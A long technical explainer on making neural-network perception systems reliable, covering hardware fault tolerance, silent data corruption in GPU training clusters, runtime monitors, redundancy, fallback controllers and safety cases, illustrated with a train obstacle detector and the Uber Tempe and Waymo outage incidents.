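Triple redundancy runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result. It can correct any fault confined to one copy, but it needs about three times the chip area and energy. With two copies, the chip can detect a disagreement but not tell which copy is wrong, so it has to repeat the calculation. Selective duplication saves more area and energy by duplicating only the parts where faults do the most harm.

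Safe-NEureka, the satellite accelerator that Tedeschi and colleagues designed, can switch between speed and safety. In its safe mode, two halves of the arithmetic circuits do the same work at slightly different times, so that one disturbance is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. If the results differ, the chip goes back a few steps and tries again. The small controller is always in triplicate, and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory. These are the costs of several designs, mostly from the comparison by Tedeschi and colleagues:

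| Design | What it repeats | Extra area | Extra time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphelios | control circuits and the most important outputs | 31% | 11% | 33% |
| Safe-NEureka, fast mode | controller only | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| Safe-NEureka, safe mode | controller and all arithmetic | 15% | 91% | 111% |
| A triplicated accelerator | everything | over 200% | about 200% | about 200% |

In tests of 100,000 simulated faults each, the safe mode reduced wrong results from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting and error-correcting circuits themselves. A small network that detects people in 96-by-96-pixel images took 5.2 milliseconds in safe mode and 2.9 milliseconds in fast mode. A satellite can therefore use the safe mode to avoid collisions and the fast mode to sort photographs.

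Repeating a calculation on the same circuits doesn't fix a permanent fault, since the results will disagree on every attempt. Some designs include spare arithmetic units that take over from defective ones, and Tedeschi and colleagues list two that need only about 3% more area. However, these designs find defects with occasional self-tests, which are too slow to catch a transient fault.

### Training for faults

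Fault-aware training simulates hardware faults while the network learns, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, so that the network relies less on any single weight. Ma and Bloom combined this with repairing weights during operation. They trained each row of weights to follow a smooth pattern, so that a corrupt weight stands out and the software can estimate its original value from the others.

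Switching on the repair reduced the extra error by 23% on average in networks that already had the special training. The whole method reduced it by 14% compared with fault-aware training alone. However, the error without faults rose by 11.8% on one of the six tasks. The method is best suited to devices without error-correcting memory, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large camera-based detector.

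### Deliberately chosen flips

All these failure rates are for faults that occur at random, but an attacker who can alter memory will choose the most harmful bits. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of 93 million bits. Thirteen random flips would probably have had little effect. Error-correcting memory offers limited protection, because an attacker can flip more bits in one word than the memory can correct.

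Rahaman and colleagues propose a circuit that monitors each layer's activations for unusual patterns. It detected up to 98% of attacks on image networks, added less than 4% to the chip's area and made the network about 10% slower. But injecting random faults cannot measure how well a network would withstand an attack, so the train's operator also has to keep outsiders away from the device and its memory.

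## Keeping large clusters running and finding chips that compute wrong results

A fault that occurs in each chip once in several years is an everyday event in a data centre with thousands of chips. Companies train large networks on clusters of GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, and training normally stops if any GPU fails. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have its first link failure after about 26 minutes.

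A failure that stops training is expensive but easy to notice. Silent data corruption is harder to notice because a defective chip returns wrong results while training continues. A railway company probably wouldn't run a large training cluster, but it may well build its obstacle detector on a network that someone else trained on one.

### How often training stops

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.78 hours on average. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

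Failures do not always increase in proportion to the number of GPUs. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta's jobs with 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, so a job 16 times larger failed only about three times as often.

Reliability has since improved. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight GPUs per server. The newer job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 97% for ByteDance's training on 9,600 GPUs.

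### Choosing the checkpoint interval

After a failure, the job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the rest of the training program's state. Saving often takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let T be the time between checkpoints, C the time needed to save one, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, which is a share T/(2M) of the time:

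lost share = C/T + T/(2M)

Multiplying the two terms gives C/(2M), whatever the value of T. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best interval is

T = √(2CM)

When a job is interrupted every 2.78 hours (167 minutes) and each save takes one minute, T is √(2 × 1 × 167), or about 18 minutes. The job then loses about 11% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work. If each save took ten seconds, the best interval would be about 7.5 minutes and the loss would fall to 4.5%.

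The formula leaves out restart time, which becomes the main source of lost time in very large clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training, before subtracting any time spent repeating lost work.

Their solution is to train 10 to 20 complete copies of the network, each on thousands of GPUs. If a GPU fails, only its copy stops, and once repaired, that copy fetches the current weights from the others. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the useful share to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the quality of the trained model, though they tested this on only 256 GPUs.

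Checkpoints help less against silent corruption. If a GPU has been computing wrong results for a day, every checkpoint from that day may be corrupted, and engineers first have to find out when the errors began.

### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Silent corruption is far more common than particle strikes would explain. Meta estimates about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by particle strikes. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones. In the 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption or other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Some of these investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

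The most detailed study of such chips is ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training work, and 13 had disrupted live training. Some of the disruptions looked exactly like software bugs. In one, a GPU miscounted while sorting data into groups, and the program crashed several lines later, in correct code. In another, engineers ran the same training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different steps in six runs and was normal in the other four.

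Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. The shares are rough because the sample is small, but they are strong evidence against testing hardware only when it arrives. Once a GPU had begun to produce wrong results, it usually produced more of them over time.

Standard stress tests each missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The manufacturers' diagnostic tools found 30%, a popular program that runs matrix multiplications continuously found 20%, and a tool that searches for inputs that trigger errors found 37.5%. These tests often fail because the errors depend on the data. One GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices wrongly only when the inputs lay in certain ranges. Four GPUs multiplied matrices correctly with 16-bit numbers but made mistakes with other number formats, so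 a test using only 16-bit numbers would have missed them. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

Some defects also cause errors only rarely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs made a mistake every time, while others made one only once in 100 million replays.

### Finding the chip by replay

ByteDance's SDCHunter repeats the training steps that caused trouble and looks for GPUs that produce different results. This requires healthy GPUs to produce identical results, down to the last bit. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change when a network card fails and data takes another route. In one experiment, training on 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the version of each operation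 and the order of communication during all its training, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

The GPUs work in groups, each of which holds a full copy of the network and divides its layers among several machines. In the first phase, SDCHunter finds the suspect group:

1. Reload a recent checkpoint after a crash or a strange jump in the loss.
2. Split the groups into two halves and give both halves the same training data as before.
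3. Calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data that passes from one block of layers to the next.
4. Compare the hashes. If two groups disagree and no majority shows which is right, run the same work on spare healthy machines.
5. Remove the machines of the group that differs and restart the training without them.

The replay takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. The second phase runs offline and finds the individual GPU:

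1. Repeat the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one.
2. Compare hashes layer by layer to find the first result that differs.
3. Look up which operation produced it, and on which GPU.
4. Replay the recorded work on that GPU many times to confirm the defect.

Splitting the search saves a lot of time because hashing only the data that passes between machines slows training by less than 4%, while hashing the output of every operation slows it almost eightfold. Heavy monitoring can also hide a defect, as it did on two GPUs where it changed the timing enough to make errors rarer.

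SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents by the time the study appeared. It found 100% of the known defective GPUs, but this is weak evidence because the test set may have been the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had identified. All the percentages in the comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a set of 40. When tested with artificial faults, it found 91%.

### Checking while training runs

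SDCHunter starts only when something looks wrong. A second ByteDance team, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), found in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that this is often too late. They ran a tool called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training. It detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. That rate equals about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two for its Gemini models.

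To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later to compute the gradients. AEGIS checks for errors by comparing fingerprints of the original and recalculated results, which must match exactly. It also uses matrix checksums on a sample of operations and repeats suspicious ones when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In production, it slowed training by 0.86%. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed because the errors occurred in a part of the program it did not cover.

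The manufacturers' diagnostics found only two of the eight faulty machines in this study. Lei and colleagues point out that all eight had passed strict stress tests before entering service, so the easily detected defects were already gone. The same probably applies to many of the GPUs in Zheng's study. All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, though some GPUs went days between errors. One passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

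A simpler detector watches the weight updates. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, measure how much the size of the update changes from one step to the next. They treat a step as suspicious if

change in update size > usual change / (0.05 × √(rise in gradient size))

If the gradient's size rises by 4, the update has to change by more than ten times the usual amount to raise an alarm. If it rises by 400, any change above the usual amount raises one. After an alarm, the program repeats the step, which takes far less work than returning to a checkpoint. The detector slowed training by about 1%, and the final loss of models with up to 1.3 billion weights returned to its fault-free value. But Altenbernd and colleagues used artificial faults on a single GPU and switched them off during the repeated step, whereas a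 real defect might corrupt the second attempt too.

### How much harm corruption does

Most silent corruption barely affects the quality of the trained model, but a small share ruins it. Engineers cannot reliably recognise the damage from the loss. Studies with real and artificial faults agree on both points.

The best evidence from real hardware is Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They trained identical models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. When they trained from scratch, the loss on faulty and healthy machines was nearly identical, although the weights steadily diverged. In a single step, the faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. When they fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one, and the answers differed no more than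 they did when the random seed was changed. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question in one test wrong. The loss jumped similarly on two other machines, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

Matrix checksums flagged few or no errors on all but one of Ma's machines. The checksums worked better in AEGIS, but it also needed other checks because many faults occur outside matrix multiplication.

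*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated lasting chip defects in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference. When faults occurred at every step, the median perplexity with one 16-bit format was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs reached at least 192.

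In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, even though they chose especially harmful faults. At 20 seconds per step, a week of training has about 30,000 steps, so one such fault a week would waste roughly 0.1% of the work. The greater dangers are a defective GPU that stays in service and a harmful error shortly before training ends.

The studies disagree about which calculations need the most protection. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass, which calculates the network's output, mostly fade, while errors in the gradients do lasting harm. *TrainSDC*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports an exception. Errors in the numbers that determine which words a language model relates to each other barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time,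 so the faults they introduced were unusually severe.

It is also unclear whether drifting weights matter. Ma's results suggest that drift usually leads to a different but equally good model. But Tyagi and colleagues found that even some models with normal perplexity were less accurate on two language tests. Both studies used models far smaller than the largest current ones.

### Why inference is harder to guard

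Corruption during training ends up in the weights, so tests of the finished network may reveal it, whereas corruption during inference happens after those tests. Errors are also easier to notice during training, because several copies of the network do comparable work, many calculations happen twice, and engineers can return to a checkpoint. During inference, a chip normally calculates each answer once, nobody knows the right answer, and the user may act on it immediately. Meta warns that one persistent fault can affect thousands of users, and that tracing it requires expensive monitoring at every stage of the service. The faulty serving software at Anthropic was hard to trace for similar reasons, even though it affected many machines.

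Operators can look for bad chips with known-answer tests, which run fixed inputs and compare the outputs with stored results from healthy hardware. The cloud provider in Ma's study does this with a short training run when it installs a machine and again when a customer returns one. Such tests catch defects that appear often and with ordinary data. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs have a 95% chance of exposing a chip that fails the test 1% of the time. For a chip that fails once in 100 million runs, the same chance takes 300 million runs. The test will never expose a defect that is triggered only by values outside its fixed inputs.

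Fleet scanning repeats tests across all machines. One of Meta's tools tests each server every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. If a chip becomes defective at a random moment in a 60-day cycle, it stays in use for 30 days on average, even if the test always detects the defect. A chip serving ten requests a second would handle about 26 million requests in that time. A second tool runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work. It covers the fleet within days but has less time for each test.

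A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for program errors that keep occurring on the same processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. But Zheng and colleagues found that this approach detected only 17.5% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because a wrong result often causes no program error.

An operator can also repeat a sample of real requests on a second chip, which tests the first chip on the data users send. Suppose the operator repeats 1% of requests, and a defective chip gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. On average, the chip will answer 100,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, before the operator detects an error.

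## Runtime monitors, backup systems and uptime

Running the same input on a second chip can expose a defective chip, but it won't expose the network's mistakes. If the network fails to detect a person on one working chip, it will fail on the other too. To catch these mistakes during use, engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input or output and can reject it. A rejection helps only if the system has a fallback, such as a second detector, a simpler controller or automatic braking.

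### Signs of a wrong answer

The simplest monitor uses the network's confidence. If it rejects every answer with less than 90% confidence, the train slows down when the network rates a frame 55% clear track and 45% person. But the monitor would accept the network's answer for the grey tarpaulin, which it rated 99% clear track.

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same frame and treats disagreement as a warning. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a person is in the frame at 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% and 70%. The average is only 28%, but the spread is a good reason to slow down. Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, and the ensemble gives no warning when all five make the same mistake.

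Other monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a small network that finds the runway during a landing. The monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.

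A second monitor in the same study checks whether the network's activations are unusual. It groups similar last-layer activations from correct detections in training and records each neuron's lowest and highest values in each group. For example, if a layer has two neurons whose values in one group ranged from 2 to 5 and from 0 to 1, a new detection with the values 3 and 0.4 fits that group, but one with 3 and 1.8 does not. The monitor rejects a detection that fits no group. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which rejects an answer if the internal features the network normally relies on are absent.

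Simple physical checks need no training. In the train camera's image, a person 480 metres away is about 18 pixels high. If the laser scanner measures that distance and the network draws a 60-pixel box around a "person", the person would have to be nearly six metres tall, so the check rejects the detection. Engineers can verify such a rule line by line, but it cannot reject a wrong answer that is physically possible, such as "clear track".

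Testers can measure a monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary recordings, but not the share of all strange inputs it would catch. Nobody has a representative sample of strange inputs, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out. A simple rule's detection rate is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all uses outside the intended conditions happen because a vehicle has left Germany, so a position check that detects 99% of those cases catches 49.5% of the total.

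### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a list of possible answers, and limits how often the right one is missing. For the train, it could work like this:

1. Collect 999 labelled encounters with obstacles that played no part in training, and take one frame from each.
2. Score each frame as one minus the probability that the network gave to the right class.
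3. Sort the scores and use the 990th smallest as the limit.
4. For each new frame, list every class whose score is within the limit.

If the limit is 0.93, the list includes every class that the network rates at 7% or more. For a frame rated 90% clear track, 8% person and 2% signal post, the list is "clear track or person", so the train slows down.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new frame shows an obstacle and comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The probability that it ranks 990th or lower, and so falls within the limit, is at least 99%. For n frames and a permitted error rate α, the rule is

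limit = the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The network does not have to be accurate, though a poor one will produce long lists that keep slowing the train. However, the old and new frames must be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new camera or the first snow breaks this assumption.

The 99% is also an average over all encounters, so if 1% of them happen in snow, the right answer could be missing from the list in every snowy encounter without violating the guarantee. For the train's target of one miss in 10,000, the team would need at least 9,999 calibration encounters, because with fewer, the rule gives a rank higher than the number of encounters.

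### Counting the errors a monitor catches

Researchers often score monitors by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that good results on such a test can give a false impression of safety. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so they propose scoring a monitor by which of the network's wrong answers it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and notes that classifiers often misclassify some of their training data.

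Dario and colleagues used this standard on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, partly because they required its boxes to match the runway closely. They tested the two monitors described above and a third that checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational domain. The first two columns give their results as percentages of all images. The last shows how many errors a monitor would catch on average if it rejected the same number of images at random:

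| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Activations | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the activation monitor did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their gains nearly add up, but the gains of three random monitors would nearly add up too. The researchers concede that the monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

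The image-property monitor was more useful on badly corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, the network got 82% of images wrong and the monitor rejected every image. But in the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network got 71% of all images right. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those failures.

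A monitor can also learn directly from the failures it needs to catch. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one trained to predict when a detector has missed a person. This approach suits the train better than a general test for unusual inputs, though the team would need many recorded misses to train the monitor.

### Thirty-six alarms an hour

The monitor on the train checks ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, and no railway could brake that often.

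Voting over several frames removes isolated alarms. If the train reacts only after three rejected frames in a row, and the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 36,000 × 0.001³ per hour, or one in about 28,000 hours. Voting also delays a real alarm by two frames, during which the train travels 5.6 metres.

But false alarms often have causes that last longer than one frame, such as a reflection on wet rails. Suppose half of the 36 wrongly rejected frames come in runs of six. These 18 frames make three runs an hour, and each run passes the vote and causes a false alarm. Three false alarms an hour is about 80,000 times the rate calculated for independent errors.

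Missed detections are correlated in the same way. If the network detects a person in 90% of frames, independently, it will detect the person in at least two of three frames 97.2% of the time. But if it misses someone because of an odd posture, it will probably miss them in all three.

Leaving more time between the frames helps only if the scene changes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that little correlation remains after a car has driven ten metres. That assumption would be optimistic for the train, because a person 600 metres away looks less than 2% larger after the train has moved ten metres.

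### Separately trained networks fail together

A second network would help most if it missed different people. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on small image-classification tasks, using networks with different designs, training data and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. If each network misses a share p of obstacles and the correlation is ρ, then

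share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that one network misses 4% of obstacles. At that rate, two independent networks would miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. If their misses had a correlation of 0.60, this would rise to 2.5%, and the second network would catch only about 38% of the obstacles the first one missed. The correlation may differ for obstacle detection, so a team should measure it before multiplying miss rates.

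Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still not independent.

Conventional programs have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Of the 27 versions, 24 had failures, and these coincided significantly more often than they would have if they were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of the coincidences. Later work found that several versions together can be more reliable than one, even when their failures aren't independent.

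Different sensors can fail for different reasons. Low sun may blind a camera without affecting radar. But *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) stresses that sensors often cover different parts of the task instead of duplicating each other, so the number of sensors is a poor measure of how much backup a system has. On the train, a short-range radar cannot back up a camera that looks 600 metres ahead.

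Sensors can also share a fault in the software that combines their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two examples: software that freezes or delays the data before combining it, and a calibration error that shifts the measured positions while every sensor still appears healthy.

### Uptime when failures share a cause

Shared causes also limit uptime. A channel, here a complete chain from sensor to brake command, is available for this share of the time:

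availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A channel that runs for 999 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for 8.8 hours a year. If two such channels fail independently and either can run the train alone, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose 5% of each channel's downtime comes from common-cause failures, which disable both at once. A shared power supply or a bad software update could do this. If u is the share of time that one channel is down and β is the shared part, then

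share of time both are down = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or about 26 minutes a year, and the second adds 28 seconds. The total is about 27 minutes, about 50 times the figure for independent channels.

The result also depends on how many channels must work before the train may run:

| Arrangement | Down per year if independent | Down per year with 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, either is enough | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
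| Two channels, both needed | 17.5 hours | 17.1 hours |
| Three channels, any two needed | 95 seconds | 28 minutes |

Requiring both channels to agree is the cautious choice, because the train stops whenever they disagree or one fails. But this arrangement would be down twice as long as a single channel. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tests a similar voter, which reports "undecided" when two different networks disagree. Three channels with a majority vote keep much of the protection and nearly all of the uptime. In both arrangements that tolerate one failed channel, causes of failure shared between channels account for almost all the downtime, so removing them matters more than adding channels.

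### Handing control to a simpler system

In the Simplex design, a simple, verified controller can take over from a more capable one that engineers cannot fully verify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. For a train approaching the end of the track that the signals have cleared, the network may stay in control as long as

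v × t + v²/(2a) < distance left

Here v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, and t is the time until the brakes act. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared and a one-second delay, the train needs 510 metres to stop, so the safe controller brakes when the remaining distance falls to 510 metres. The monitor might return control to the network only once 700 metres are clear, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable.

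Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran both controllers on one chip, separated by software that protects the safe controller from crashes, delays and attacks on the neural network's side. Sharing a chip saves space and power, but if the chip failed, both controllers would stop working.

The signal rule is easy to verify because the train can measure its speed and position without the network. A rule about people on the track is harder to verify because the monitor would first have to detect them. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself. Nobody has clearly shown that they can for long-range obstacle detection.

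Aircraft have more limits that a simple program can check. In July 2023, neural networks flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that the flight computer limited the size of the network's commands. If the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits, the computer disconnected the network, and the aircraft automatically levelled off, held its speed and gave control to a remote pilot.

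Before the flight, the test team analysed these safeguards assuming that the network could do anything at any time. They found that the command limits did not stop dangerous combinations of permitted commands, or commands that swung back and forth with growing force. The team also could not easily change the limits that triggered disconnection, so they could test disconnection only by flying up to the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the network was in control.

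A gentler version mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The mixing factor λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The system passed all 14 tests, though acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The study shows that the method works on a real jet, but a network may make different mistakes from the pilot's.

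### Tempe: a filter against false alarms

Uber's test car in Tempe waited one second before slowing for the woman in its path, because a filter meant to prevent false alarms also delayed the car's response to real hazards. According to the NTSB, the company expected the operator to act during this pause, but the car did not alert her until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared could avoid the collision completely. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began and needed about 27 metres to stop at that limit. Braking at the limit from that point would still have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to under 20, if the brakes had responded instantly.

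Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, the car's independent backup, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands. These were real problems, but Uber did not replace the lost protection. In the three simulated variations where Volvo's system did not prevent the collision, it still reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour.

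That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained.

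The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's braking switched on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

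### San Francisco: a backup that everyone needed at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the street for an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

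An invented example shows how quickly such a queue grows. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On a normal day, 1,000 cars send 100 requests an hour between them, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car sends two requests an hour, or 2,000 in total. After one hour, 1,400 requests are waiting, and the last car in the queue will wait another 2 hours and 20 minutes. Having staff available 99.9% of the time on ordinary days does not help most of the cars during the power cut.

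SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though it may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

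Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

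### Slowing down before stopping

In Tempe, Uber delayed necessary braking by trying to avoid needless braking. In San Francisco, waiting for confirmation may have been safe for each car, but hundreds of waiting cars endangered people elsewhere. Changing a monitor's threshold reduces one of these risks only by increasing the other.

Cofer describes a design for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Monitors based on satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors check the aircraft's position. The system can then choose "normal", "slow" or "halt". The "slow" option shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft needs to stop on the runway less often.

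The same approach suits the train. At 50 kilometres an hour, it can stop in about 120 metres instead of 480. It could slow down after one doubtful frame, return to full speed once the camera and scanner have agreed for several seconds, and stop if the doubt remains. Physical checks that are almost never wrong, such as a check for a frozen camera, could still trigger the brakes immediately.

The operator also needs a plan for many trains stopping at once, because a train that stops safely can block the line for the trains behind it and for rescuers. Drivers or remote staff could move the trains at walking pace to the next station, if there are enough people for the whole fleet. A drill in which every train needs help at the same time would show whether the operator has enough people.

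## Approving a network for use and watching it in service

Before the train carries anyone, its builders have to convince people outside the project that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. European railway engineers already write safety cases for signalling equipment under the standard EN 50129.

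### A safety case for the train

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The detector is safe" is too vague. A better claim is that, on one named line and in the written conditions, the train overlooks an obstacle less than once in ten million hours. The argument divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
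|---|---|---|
| The train slows or stops outside its operational domain | tests of the rules for fog, snow and speed | a condition nobody listed |
| The network misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 | 30,000 fresh encounters without a miss | obstacles the labellers also overlooked |
| The laser scanner misses at most 1% of the obstacles the network misses | scanner tests on obstacles that earlier networks missed | obstacles that are hard for both sensors |
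| Chip faults cause at most one miss in 100 million hours | fault injection, memory-error records | faults in circuits the tests left out |
| The brakes act in time | software tests, track tests | an overloaded computer |
| The operator would notice if any of this changed | drift tests, drills | right answers that arrive too late |

The failure rates must total no more than the permitted 10⁻⁷ per hour. At two encounters a day, the network and scanner both miss 2/24 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, obstacles per hour. Chip faults add 1 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ for all other failures.

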